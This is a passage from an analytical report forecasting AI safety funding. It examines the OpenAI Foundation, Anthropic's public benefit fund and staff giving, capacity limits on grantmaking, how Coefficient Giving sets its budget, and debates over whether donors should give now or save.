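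The OpenAI Foundation has announced more for other causes so far. In April it announced $100m for life sciences, starting with Alzheimer's disease. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125m of grants for scientific datasets. Another $50m went to 163 community nonprofits, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Between August and late September, the foundation posted news on its website about weather and crop forecasting for small farmers and about voice technology, but nothing about new grants for AI model safety.

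Even approved money can take a while to arrive. The $1bn target counts signed grant agreements, and by late September the foundation had paid out nearly $200m, according to an *Inside Philanthropy* report that Manifund cites. The resilience team is also small, and Manifund could find only three publicly named members. AI safety groups have no way to apply to the foundation.

The foundation's recent appointments are more encouraging. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, joined its board in September. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, moved to the foundation in July. It is also hiring a programme officer for AI model safety, which it would be unlikely to do if it planned only a few grants.

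The foundation has promised $25bn in total for AI resilience and curing diseases, but has not said how it will divide the money between them or set a deadline. If half went to resilience over ten years, and a quarter of that half went to model safety, the field would get about $310m a year. If existing funders hold steady, that would be about three times the $80m to $110m of new money needed for total funding to stay ahead of inflation.

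If the foundation pays out 10% of its assets a year, 14% of its grants would have to go to AI safety for Chuzeville's forecast to come true. The resilience programme's $130m is 13% of the $1bn, so the forecast looks reasonable on this point if the whole programme counts as AI safety. But Chuzeville defines AI safety strictly, and model safety alone would be about 3%.

OpenAI the company makes its own grants. For one set, it chose 14 organisations from more than 400 applicants, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*. One was the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which will build an international system for sharing warnings about AI and biological weapons. The company also pays think tanks to study taxes and workers' benefits, as described in OpenAI's *new policy ideas for the intelligence age*.

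### Anthropic's public benefit fund

Anthropic's new fund, which holds 5% of the company, may give AI safety even less. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund "might explore" large donations to nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people. Its one detailed example is helping workers who lose out because of AI, a problem to which the company has already committed $200m.

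In the announcement, Anthropic also explains why safety research isn't on the list. It regards that research as useful to both the public and its business, so it keeps the work inside the company. The fund is for things Anthropic can't do as part of its business. Safety research done outside the company could still qualify, since a grant to a university brings Anthropic no direct profit, but the announcement doesn't mention it.

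Anthropic owns the fund through a limited liability company, which, unlike a private foundation, doesn't have to pay out 5% of its assets each year. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, says in AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) that under this arrangement "transparency is voluntary", though Anthropic has promised to report on what the fund does. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". Anthropic can claim a tax deduction only once it has donated the shares to a charity, which gives it one reason to use charities.

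The fund's shares can't pay for lobbying or political donations in any country. That would rule out grants to persuade legislators to regulate AI, though probably not grants for policy research.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff care about

Anthropic's founders and employees are much more likely than most rich donors to give to AI safety. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco early this year, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. Co-founder Ben Mann wrote a 2019 blog post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei.

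But thirty people are a tiny part of a staff of thousands, and effective altruists often give to other causes. GiveWell's top charities provide bed nets, malaria medicine, vitamin supplements and vaccines. Coefficient Giving says it has raised more than $300m from outside donors for global health and wellbeing in the last few years, and it also runs an animal welfare fund. An Anthropic employee who lets specialists choose where to give may therefore fund malaria prevention rather than AI safety.

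The founders have said little about which causes they will fund. In May, Daniela Amodei told the Associated Press that she expected Anthropic's success to bring more support for disease research and for sharing AI's prosperity around the world. Her husband co-founded GiveWell, so global health would be a natural choice for her. The only specific donation anyone has publicly predicted is the gift to Trump Accounts that Treasury Secretary Bessent mentioned.

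Some donors who care most about AI risk will give to politicians instead of charities. Anthropic gave $20m to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. Transformer found that Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four such candidates. One AI safety researcher reported giving $129,000 in 2025, more than a year's income, mostly to similar campaigns. These gifts don't count as AI safety funding, but they are far smaller than what Anthropic staff have pledged to charity.

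Nobody has surveyed the donors about their plans, so every figure for the share going to AI safety is a guess or a comparison with another funder. The table shows how much new donors would have to give to all causes in 2028 for their AI safety giving to reach $110m, the top of the range needed to keep up with inflation.

| Share going to AI safety | Where the share comes from | Giving needed for all causes |
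| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Coefficient's split in 2026 | $220m |
| 47% | Founders in Chuzeville's model, if they pay out 10% a year | $234m |
| 21% | LessWrong guess for the pledges of founders and staff | $524m |
| 13% | OpenAI Foundation, all resilience grants | $846m |
| 3% | OpenAI Foundation, model safety only | $3.4bn |

The LessWrong guess leaves out safety work that its author considers useless, so the full share would be higher than 21%. The guess is probably the best of these figures for Anthropic's donors. The founders and many of the staff chose to work at a company that presents itself as focused on safety. But Coefficient has spent a decade building a team to find AI safety grants, and few new donors will have anything similar by 2028.

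The middle estimate on Manifold's small prediction market implies that charities will receive about $750m a year from Anthropic money. If 21% of that went to AI safety, the field would get $158m a year, enough for its funding to grow if existing funders keep giving the same amount. It would get only about $23m if its share were 3%.

### Established foundations

Older foundations are also putting money into AI, mostly for purposes other than safety. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten US funders that includes the MacArthur and Ford foundations, said at its launch in October 2025 that it would spend $500m over five years. Its stated priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security. Of these, only security is likely to cover much catastrophic risk. If security got a fifth of the money and half of that went to catastrophic risk, AI safety would gain $10m a year.

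The long-established Rockefeller Foundation has joined the new OpenAI Foundation in a $50m partnership to help cities improve public services with AI. None of that money goes to AI safety.

Schmidt Sciences funds AI safety, but Manifund says the funder's wider AI work focuses more on useful applications and making AI more capable. Schmidt Sciences invited three sets of AI safety proposals in 2026 and had not announced any winners by 1 November.

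These foundations may be making a reasonable choice. Job losses and harm to children are easier to see than a future loss of control over AI, and a foundation with decades of experience in education may do more good in that field. But newspaper reports of billions for "AI philanthropy" or "responsible AI" are very weak evidence of how much money AI safety will get.

### Whether donors will fund work that could slow their company down

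Money that goes to AI safety may not reach the work that some people in the field consider most important. Critics expect donors with Anthropic shares to prefer research that AI companies are comfortable with, such as alignment and voluntary testing, over campaigns for a pause in AI development. One commenter quoted by Transformer predicts that these donors will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer also says that MIRI, the campaign group PauseAI and the nonprofit Evitable are unlikely to receive much.

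The donors could be acting in good faith. Someone who believed that building advanced AI was reckless probably wouldn't have joined Anthropic, and those who did join work every day with colleagues who think the risks are manageable. Karnofsky has argued for helping companies do more "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". A donor who agrees with him would see a pause campaign as a poor use of money.

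Some critics go further and say that such donors will mostly pay for research that AI companies were already doing. If a company responded by doing less of it, grants would rise without much extra research. This is speculation for now, and a company that sells AI models needs alignment research for its own products.

Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a harsh critic of effective altruism, is more hopeful. He told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic employees using their money to improve their own industry, because they know it better than anyone. They may also know which outside critics are worth funding. Anthropic has said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, and that the company would expect to do so if its rivals verifiably did the same. Its staff could fund research on verifying a pause without contradicting their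 employer.

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two early investors in Anthropic, already support people who want much stricter limits on AI. According to Manifund, Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches. Both men fund Lightcone Commons, whose evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, two of the best-known advocates of halting the development of superintelligent AI. However, Tallinn and Moskovitz were rich before Anthropic existed and neither works there, so they may be a poor guide to what its employees will do.

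The evidence on the other side isn't strong either. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But funders turn down most groups, and a refusal alone doesn't show why. A better test would be whether funding for groups that call for binding limits on AI companies grows more slowly than funding for the field as a whole over the next few years.

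### Recipients that can't take the money

Some organisations will turn the money down. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their executives. It also refuses money from "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". In practice it has usually been stricter, and has declined donations to protect its reputation for impartiality.

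METR's rule excludes Anthropic's public benefit fund and probably most of the founders' money. It probably excludes the OpenAI Foundation too, because the foundation controls an AI company. An ordinary Anthropic engineer who never deals with METR could donate under the stated rule, though perhaps not under METR's stricter practice.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses money from companies that develop frontier AI and, currently, from their employees. It accepts money from Longview, and Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. If Anthropic staff gave to either funder, some of their money could reach Tarbell indirectly. Tarbell's stated rule doesn't specify how it would treat such money.

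Other groups have looser rules. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer looked in March, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from AI company employees. These groups can gain more from a boom, but a commenter quoted by Transformer warned that opponents could easily portray them as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders".

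The conflict is most serious for organisations that check Anthropic's claims. Anthropic's February safety policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety work, and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky has noted that the company's employees could become a major source of donations to nonprofits of this kind. An evaluator could formally comply with the rule and still rely on donations from people whose wealth depends on Anthropic's share price.

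Suppose an evaluator with strict rules about whose money it can take has a budget of $20m, of which $12m comes from Coefficient and $8m from donors without ties to AI companies. AI safety funding then doubles from $1.85bn to $3.7bn, and all the new money comes from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff. The evaluator can't take any of it, so its budget stays at $20m.

Even if funding for the field doubled, this group, one of the best placed to check AI companies, could easily end up worse off. If richer organisations bid up salaries by 20%, the same $20m budget would pay for about a sixth fewer people. If Coefficient also decided that the field now had plenty of money and cut its grant by a quarter, the budget would fall to $17m.

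Existing funders could prevent this by swapping grants with the new donors. If Anthropic's staff took over $12m of Coefficient's grants to alignment researchers, Coefficient could double its grant to the evaluator without spending more overall. Astralis, which refuses AI company money, could also help. It is considering funding oversight of AI companies and hopes to make $100m of grants in 2027.

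## How fast money can be granted and used

A shortage of grantmakers is more likely to limit a boom in AI safety funding than to prevent growth. Muehlhauser writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30m in the first year, and perhaps more than $100m. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, suggests a lower range of $10m to $30m. Even at $10m each, 11 more grantmakers could handle the $110m a year of new money that would keep total funding ahead of inflation. Chuzeville's $6.84bn a year would require about 70 grantmakers at $100m each, or about 680 at $10m each.

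### The steps from a donation to research

Before a donation pays for research, a grantmaker has to find a project, check the plan and the people behind it, and get the grant approved. The recipient then has to hire and supervise researchers.

Finding projects takes the most staff time for each dollar. Some projects arrive as applications, but Coefficient increasingly decides what work is missing and looks for someone to found an organisation to do it. Muehlhauser (posting as lukeprog, 2025) wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want done, such as developing policy in countries the field has neglected. Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals so that staff could work on this search. A bigger budget won't speed up the search unless the funder also hires people to do it.

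Larger grants take less time per dollar to check, since a $20m proposal doesn't need 100 times as much investigation as a $200,000 one. Most of the grants above $20m that Coefficient has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from this year.

Funders can decide faster without extra money. Coefficient Giving now usually requires approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated the grant. It approved $10m for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Decision times listed by Manifund vary widely. For funders that decide in rounds, the table's times start at the application deadline.

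| Programme | Time to a decision |
| --- | --- |
| BlueDot, grants of up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
| BlueDot, career transition grants of up to $200,000 | 12 days on average |
| BlueDot, seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 | About 4 weeks |
| Transformative AI Fund | 6 to 8 weeks, currently longer |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | About 2 months planned |
| Coefficient, open calls | Up to 3 months |
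| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 main round | More than 5 months |

Money helps more with hiring, because organisations can offer higher salaries. But the field may gain little if a new employee comes from another safety organisation. Some organisations can grow quickly. BlueDot, for example, went from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach about 50 over the next year.

Supervisors are harder to hire, because they need experience. Hazell quotes Alexander Berger's account of MATS, the training programme for AI safety researchers, which received its first $250,000 from Coefficient in 2019. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes around 100 at a time, accepting 4% to 7% of applicants. Many people want to enter the field, but MATS needed years to build the capacity to train them.

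### How many grantmakers there are

Hazell estimated in March that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Other writers have often repeated the figure, but Hazell made it in 20 minutes and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar roles raised the estimate to between 70 and 90.

Manifund's staff figures for 13 funders add up to 140. Coefficient accounts for 75 of these, of whom 43 work on grants in AI-focused teams and the rest are a share of its operations, communications and partnerships staff. Counting only the 43 lowers the total to 108, which is still above Hazell's wider estimate. Funders have hired since March, and Manifund counts everyone at some of the smaller organisations, including engineers.

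These totals understate how much capacity part-time grantmakers add. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used 12 part-time evaluators in its main round this year, and Lightcone Commons has 15. About 40 other people can approve fast grants for SFF, each with a budget of $400,000 to $500,000.

At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw the organisation reject or delay proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund, mostly because nobody had time to assess them properly. Muehlhauser reports that it often hires fewer grantmakers than it planned, and in May it extended a deadline because too few people had applied. Both men were trying to attract recruits, so they had reason to stress the shortage. But Coefficient's technical safety team roughly tripled in size over a year, and its grants rose from $40m in 2024 to more than $140m in 2025. By its own account, impact per dollar stayed about the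 same, which is what one would expect if staff time had been the limit.

The blogger Scott Alexander questioned whether hiring one fewer grantmaker could leave millions unspent. In a reply to Muehlhauser, he named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could use an extra $10m well. He also said that SFF hires temporary evaluators, sometimes including him, who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation.

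Muehlhauser answered that some good organisations are looking for other funders so that they depend less on Coefficient. He said some could use more money, but Coefficient has better options for spending it, and others are waiting because Coefficient hasn't had time to reassess them. He expected his new hires to spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders, which takes much longer than answering applications.

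Alexander's main point still holds despite this reply. Part-time evaluators can move a lot of money to existing organisations, at least while they have room to grow. The shortage of full-time grantmakers matters most for creating new organisations.

### Closures and delays at smaller funds

The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5m to $6m a year through 2024 but only $1.2m in 2025, when it made 20 grants instead of its usual 100 to 200. When EA Funds closed the fund in August 2026, it still had about $3.7m, three times what it gave in 2025. The outgoing managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has one full-time employee and had published no grants by 1 November.

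The Long-Term Future Fund's closure is weak evidence of a limit on grantmaking across the whole field, because other funders took over much of its work. BlueDot made about $9m of small grants for AI safety and biosecurity in the first ten months of 2026, more than the fund used to give in a year. Several of the fund's managers plan to keep making grants part-time elsewhere.

SFF closed applications for its 2026 main round on 22 April and published its recommendations more than five months later, on 30 September. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the organisation behind the fund, said the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications the fund's evaluators wanted to fund had not gone ahead.

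Yet the round's $63m was more than double SFF's top estimate and 84% more than it recommended in 2025. The number of grants rose by only 31%, from 88 to 115, so much of the extra money went into larger grants. The average grant rose from $390,000 to $549,000.

Lightcone Commons expected to distribute $15m to $25m in its first round and now expects about $45m. It had planned to have recommendations ready around 23 October but had published no results by 1 November, though one recipient had announced a grant. It aims to run monthly rounds, and its founder hopes to cut the average decision time to two or three weeks.

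Both funds were slow or late in publishing results, but they still distributed far more money than they had planned, so the delays did little to limit the yearly total. The field may have lost some people to the delays, since an applicant without savings can't always wait five months for an answer.

### How much the field can use well

Chuzeville thinks the field could use $0.92bn well in 2028, only 13% of that year's money in his base case. In his model, capacity doesn't catch up until 2033, by which time about $20bn is unspent. Capacity reaches $14.86bn in 2035, having grown by 49% a year since 2028, almost exactly the average growth in funding from 2014 to 2024.

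Chuzeville's estimate of $0.92bn for 2028 is probably too low. Under his strict definition of AI safety, funding in 2026 is already around $0.52bn to $0.72bn, more than double the 2025 figure. Even if his estimate is right, funding under that definition would still be higher in 2028 than in 2026 after inflation.

Large grants don't prove that recipients can use the money. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108m is a base amount, and the other $52m depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. Nearly a third of Coefficient's largest AI safety grant may therefore never be paid out.

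Absorptive capacity isn't a fixed limit either. The LessWrong forecast from this spring includes a guess that doubling the field's spending from about $1bn a year would roughly halve what an extra dollar achieves. If each further doubling did the same, an extra dollar at $8bn a year would do an eighth as much good as one at $1bn. Donors with no better use for their money might still give it.

### Project Tailwind

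In September, Coefficient Giving launched a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, partly to prepare the field for more money. Its *Project Tailwind* describes a talent scout programme, a bounty for referring successful founders, and pitch days with other organisations. Coefficient thinks many staff at frontier AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three sizes of funding.

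| Stage | Amount | Period | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2m | 9 to 18 months | Develop an idea and build a team |
| Seed | $2m to $20m | 18 to 36 months | Launch and expand an organisation |
| Scale | $20m to $200m or more | Not stated | Start very large or expand a proven organisation |

Promising candidates submit a proposal and then have a short pitch meeting, after which Coefficient aims to decide and pay quickly. Pre-seed applicants don't need to have set up an organisation, and can apply for seed funding within three months if the work goes well. Coefficient doesn't expect to answer every submission. It automatically filters out those its systems flag as AI-written, and it may stop taking submissions if too many arrive.

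Seed grants alone couldn't use all the money in the largest forecasts. A $20m grant spent over 18 months comes to about $13m a year, so spending $6.84bn a year would take more than 500 organisations with grants of that size. Halcyon Futures, which helps start safety organisations and companies, reports 30 launches in total. If organisations instead spent $200m each over three years, about 100 could use the same amount, but very few people have run a safety organisation that large.

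Muehlhauser accepts that founders are scarce too. In a footnote to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, he argues that grantmakers can find more of them by searching longer, and says that much of Coefficient's success has come from people outside its existing networks.

### From the end of the lock-up to a researcher's first day

In March the LessWrong author guessed that Anthropic's staff would start giving at least as much as Coefficient three to nine months after a listing, which would be February to August 2027. February looks optimistic, because staff may have to wait until mid-May to sell most of their shares.

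The table follows three possible donations. It assumes that hiring takes four months and that an Anthropic founder needs three months after the lock-up to choose where to give. The new organisation spends a year on pre-seed funding before it hires its first researcher.

| Step | Staff donor, existing organisation, fast | Staff donor, existing organisation, slower | Anthropic founder, new organisation |
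| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lock-up ends | May 2027 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| Donor is ready to give | May 2027 | August 2027 | February 2028 |
| Funder approves the grant | June 2027, after two weeks | November 2027, after three months | July 2028, after five months |
| Pre-seed year ends | Not needed | Not needed | July 2029 |
| First new researcher starts | October 2027 | March 2028 | November 2029 |

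The last grant would count towards funding in 2028, although the organisation wouldn't hire its first researcher until 16 months after approval. Its founders could do some useful work in the meantime.

By then AI may be able to do the researcher's job. Muehlhauser wrote in May that many employees of frontier AI companies increasingly expected full automation of AI research within a year or two. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. On that forecast, the researcher who starts in October 2027 might have only a few months of work, or none, before such AI arrives.

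Later money could still help, because the forecasts may be wrong and people would still be needed to check the work of AI researchers and advise governments. But Coefficient argues that money is worth more today than in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new pathogens, made a similar argument in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), and considered using savings to give more than his usual 50%.

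### Buying AI labour

If AI systems could do good safety research, donors could pay for more of it without waiting for organisations to hire. The LessWrong author would save most of the fortune to spend on this research during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Most of the cost would be inference, the computing power used to run a trained model.

Funders could then give a few trusted organisations much larger budgets instead of finding hundreds of founders. If 100 researchers each directed $10m of AI work a year, they would spend $1bn, more than Chuzeville thinks the whole field could use well in 2028. Coefficient already encourages grantees to ask for more money for computing power, though so far this mostly supports human researchers.

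People would still have to choose the questions and judge the answers. Judging is especially hard in alignment research, where a flawed argument that a system is safe can look convincing. If people could check only a small part of the output, more computing power would mostly produce unchecked results. AI companies might also keep their best systems for themselves, or raise prices when demand was highest.

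The LessWrong post leaves open whether donors could spend $10bn or more well in this way, and recommends giving more now in any case. If AI can do reliable safety research by 2028, grants to pay for it could grow very quickly. If donors expect that to happen later, they may keep their money invested until then, and grants in 2028 could stay flat.

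## Why existing funders might give less or wait

If new donors give the $110m a year that AI safety funding needs to outpace inflation, Coefficient Giving could offset that money by cutting its own AI grants by 11%. It currently plans to increase them, but its budget depends heavily on one couple, and it will have reasons to rethink how much it gives once other donors arrive.

### How Coefficient sets its budget

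Coefficient Giving estimates how much good each possible grant would do per dollar and funds those above a minimum standard, its "bar". When its donors have more money, it can lower the bar and fund more projects. It also tries to make the last dollar spent on each cause about equally useful, so AI safety competes for money with malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. Budgets have grown for nearly every cause this year, but Alexander Berger wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that Coefficient still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions".

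Coefficient Giving's bar for global health grants has moved a lot as Good Ventures' wealth has changed. A bar of 1,000x means a dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a health grant, that means saving a year of healthy life for $100 or less. According to Coefficient's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), the bar was about 1,000x in 2022–23 and then rose to about 2,100x, partly because assets had fallen. By December 2025, Good Ventures' available assets had grown by about half in two years, and the bar was 2,000x. Coefficient lowered it to 1,000x in July 2026.

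The fall in assets may also explain part of the drop in AI safety grants in 2023.

Even Coefficient finds its AI budget hard to predict. In March its chief executive, Berger, warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time helping to create organisations instead of enlarging existing grants. By September, AI giving was on course to roughly triple. In another year, it could fall well short of what Coefficient expects.

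### Where Good Ventures' money comes from

Coefficient directed more than $1bn in 2025 across all its causes. Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $200m of that, more than twice what they gave in 2024, but the couple behind Good Ventures still provided about four fifths of the money.

Dustin Moskovitz, who left Facebook to start the software company Asana, and Cari Tuna say in *Our Story* that they always wanted to give away the vast majority of their wealth. Good Ventures' *Form 990-PF*, its tax return for the year to June 2023, lists $5.86bn of assets. About 41% was in company shares and 40% in a broad category of other investments, with most of the rest in bonds and cash. During that year the foundation sold $2bn of listed securities that had cost it $235m. A gain that large suggests the shares had been held since a company's early days, most likely Facebook's, so the foundation may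 have been diversifying.

The return is more than three years old. If those assets have since grown by half, they are now worth about $8.8bn, enough for a little over four years of giving at $2bn a year. The couple's personal fortune would add to that, and the foundation already relies on it. The foundation received $1.9bn in the year to June 2023, about five times what it gave away.

The couple have given away more than $5bn through the foundation, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna by Stanford PACS, a university centre for the study of philanthropy. Tuna said they were approaching a "spend-down rate", meaning that their giving would eventually use up the fortune. That should help funding over the next few years. But the foundation has no staff of its own, and the couple held two of its three board seats in 2023, so few people could stop them if they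 changed their minds about AI safety.

### What happened when Good Ventures withdrew

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, wouldn't take on new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. It planned to keep increasing its grants in the areas it still supported. Even a 10% cut to AI safety would have removed less than $17m of the $168m that Coefficient committed to the field that year.

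Individual groups could suffer much more, because a group working entirely within one of those sub-causes could lose its main funder at once. A commenter on *An update from Good Ventures* defended Moskovitz by saying that everyone else gave less to the commenter's favourite causes. That was probably true, and it meant that a group he dropped would struggle to replace him.

Coefficient has tried to reduce this dependence. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that Coefficient can usually offer outside donors grants that do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' least effective AI safety grants. One reason is that Good Ventures leaves some strong projects unfunded, such as conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. Policy groups also gain credibility from donors who share their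 politics or come from the country where they work. Coefficient already advises more than 20 individual donors and is using this estimate to recruit more, so it has an incentive to estimate high. But outside donors can certainly fund good projects that Good Ventures won't.

Good Ventures might also give less if other donors cut back. Many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from Good Ventures, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. Suppose a group takes no more than half its budget from Good Ventures and receives $5m from it and $5m from others. If the others cut their giving to $3m, Good Ventures can give only $3m too, and the budget falls from $10m to $6m.

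Relying on one funder also exposes the whole field to that funder's mistakes. Coefficient admits it was slow to notice that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a much smaller funder, was already funding this research.

### Why investment gains won't return to AI safety

Coefficient also invests in AI and biosecurity companies, but its rule is to give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which limits what AI safety can gain if those companies succeed. Manifund says Coefficient announced the rule on 22 October 2026. The malaria charity says Coefficient expects to invest several hundred million dollars this way by the end of 2027, though nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

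Suppose Coefficient invests $200m in safety companies, its shares rise to $1bn in value, and it gives them to a charity that buys mosquito nets. If Coefficient had kept the shares, it could have used the $1bn for AI safety grants. The companies may still do useful safety work with the original $200m. But an investment doesn't count as AI safety funding, so moving money from grants to investments lowers the total even if it pays for the same research.

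Some of the gain could indirectly help fund AI safety. If the malaria charity became rich enough to need less from Coefficient, Good Ventures would have more left for other causes.

### How much new money replaces old money

Tuna says that Coefficient looks for causes that are important, neglected and tractable (extra work could make real progress). AI safety will become less neglected as new donors arrive, so a funder with these criteria may decide that its money would do more good elsewhere. With this displacement, total funding still rises, but by less than the new donors give.

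New donors to AI safety may displace less existing funding than this suggests, because global health is likely to gain new donors too. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving says it is preparing for "potentially billions in new philanthropic capital". If all the causes it funds become less neglected at about the same rate, Coefficient has little reason to move money between them.

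Economists have mostly studied displacement by measuring how private donations change when a charity gets a government grant. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, followed more than 8,000 US charities and found that each extra dollar from the government reduced private donations by about 75 cents, mostly because the charities did less fundraising, not because donors chose to leave. De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government Support and Charitable Donations*, combined the results of many studies and found that an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by 64 cents on average in laboratory experiments but raised them by 6 cents in studies outside the laboratory.

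The table applies these results to AI safety and shows how much new donors would have to give for the total to rise by $110m.

| Effect of each new dollar on existing giving | Evidence | New money needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises by 6 cents | Average outside the laboratory | $104m |
| Falls by 64 cents | Average in laboratory experiments | $306m |
| Falls by 75 cents | US charities | $440m |

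If new donors gave $500m, funding would be flat only if existing funders cut their giving by at least 78 cents for every new dollar. If Chuzeville's forecast of $6.84bn is right, funding would grow even if existing funders stopped giving, because they give less than $2bn. Cuts by existing funders therefore matter most if new donors give a modest amount.

None of these studies measured how one large philanthropist responds to another. The finding about fundraising may still apply, because an AI safety group with a large grant from Anthropic's staff might stop looking for other donors. But some groups are already seeking new donors so that they depend less on Coefficient.

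Global health offers a closer comparison, since Coefficient is itself the source of the new money there. In July it raised its 2026 commitment to the charities that GiveWell recommends from $175m to $1bn. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) warned that other donors might leave because GiveWell would now have to fund less effective projects. It called some of this reaction "perfectly rational" but urged donors not to overdo it. In *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a forum discussion of the news, one donor wondered whether small organisations might now need the money more.

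Coefficient has also responded when other donors gave less than expected. GiveWell projected in 2023 that it would raise $421m from other donors in 2024, but it raised $307m. The shortfall left better projects unfunded, which was a minor reason Coefficient renewed its support. If Coefficient treats AI safety the same way, it will give less when new donors give generously and more when they fall short. That would make both a huge boom and a fall in funding less likely, as long as Good Ventures still has the money.

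### Coefficient's plan to spend faster

So far, the prospect of new donors has made Coefficient Giving give more. In global health, it expects the cost of saving a life to rise once more funders support similar programmes, so it wants to spend before then. It also wants organisations to grow now, so that they can use larger gifts later. Coefficient says it defers more to Good Ventures' long-standing preference for faster spending because it expects more money in future.

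Coefficient Giving aims to keep increasing its AI and biosecurity grants as long as it finds projects worth backing. This is good evidence against a sharp cut in 2027, but weaker evidence about 2028. Coefficient describes its extra money for GiveWell's charities as a "one-off surge" and hopes other funders will take over. It could come to see its AI grants as temporary too if Anthropic's staff and founders started giving on a large scale.

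Spending early can also make funding look flat, because growth is measured from 2026. Suppose Coefficient had planned to give AI safety $1bn a year from 2026 to 2028, but moved $300m from 2028 to 2026. The field would still receive $3bn over the three years, but Coefficient's annual giving would fall by nearly half, from $1.3bn in 2026 to $0.7bn in 2028.

The worse possibility is that Coefficient spends early and the new donors never come, which would leave it with less money for the years when the field needed it most. Coefficient says this is "quite possible", since its expectations depend on the value of "some extremely volatile assets".

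### MacAskill's case for saving

Some donors may hold money back on purpose. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, argues that large donors should invest most of their money now and give it away during an intelligence explosion. He set out the idea in Forethought's podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*

MacAskill thinks a donor who invests with rapid AI progress in mind could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times their money, because markets don't seem to have priced in what advanced AI will do. The money would also buy more later. If AI systems could fully replace human workers, organisations would no longer be slowed down by hiring, and donors could direct AI researchers to work on pandemic defences, computer security or ways to understand AI models. He also expects "crazy philanthropic bargains" for anyone who adapts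 to this world faster than large institutions do.

MacAskill thinks money could still matter a great deal after the most powerful AI systems arrive, because futures in which humanity survives could differ enormously in how good they are. He therefore rejects the assumption, held by most donors who worry about AI, that they must spend before it becomes extremely capable. The argument is weaker for donors mainly trying to prevent a catastrophe, since one could happen before they spend the money.

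A draft by MacAskill, described in Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, suggests that a large donor might give about 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks it should be 30% to 50%. A donor with $10bn would give about $150m a year under MacAskill's suggestion and $0.9bn to $1.5bn a year under Manifund's.

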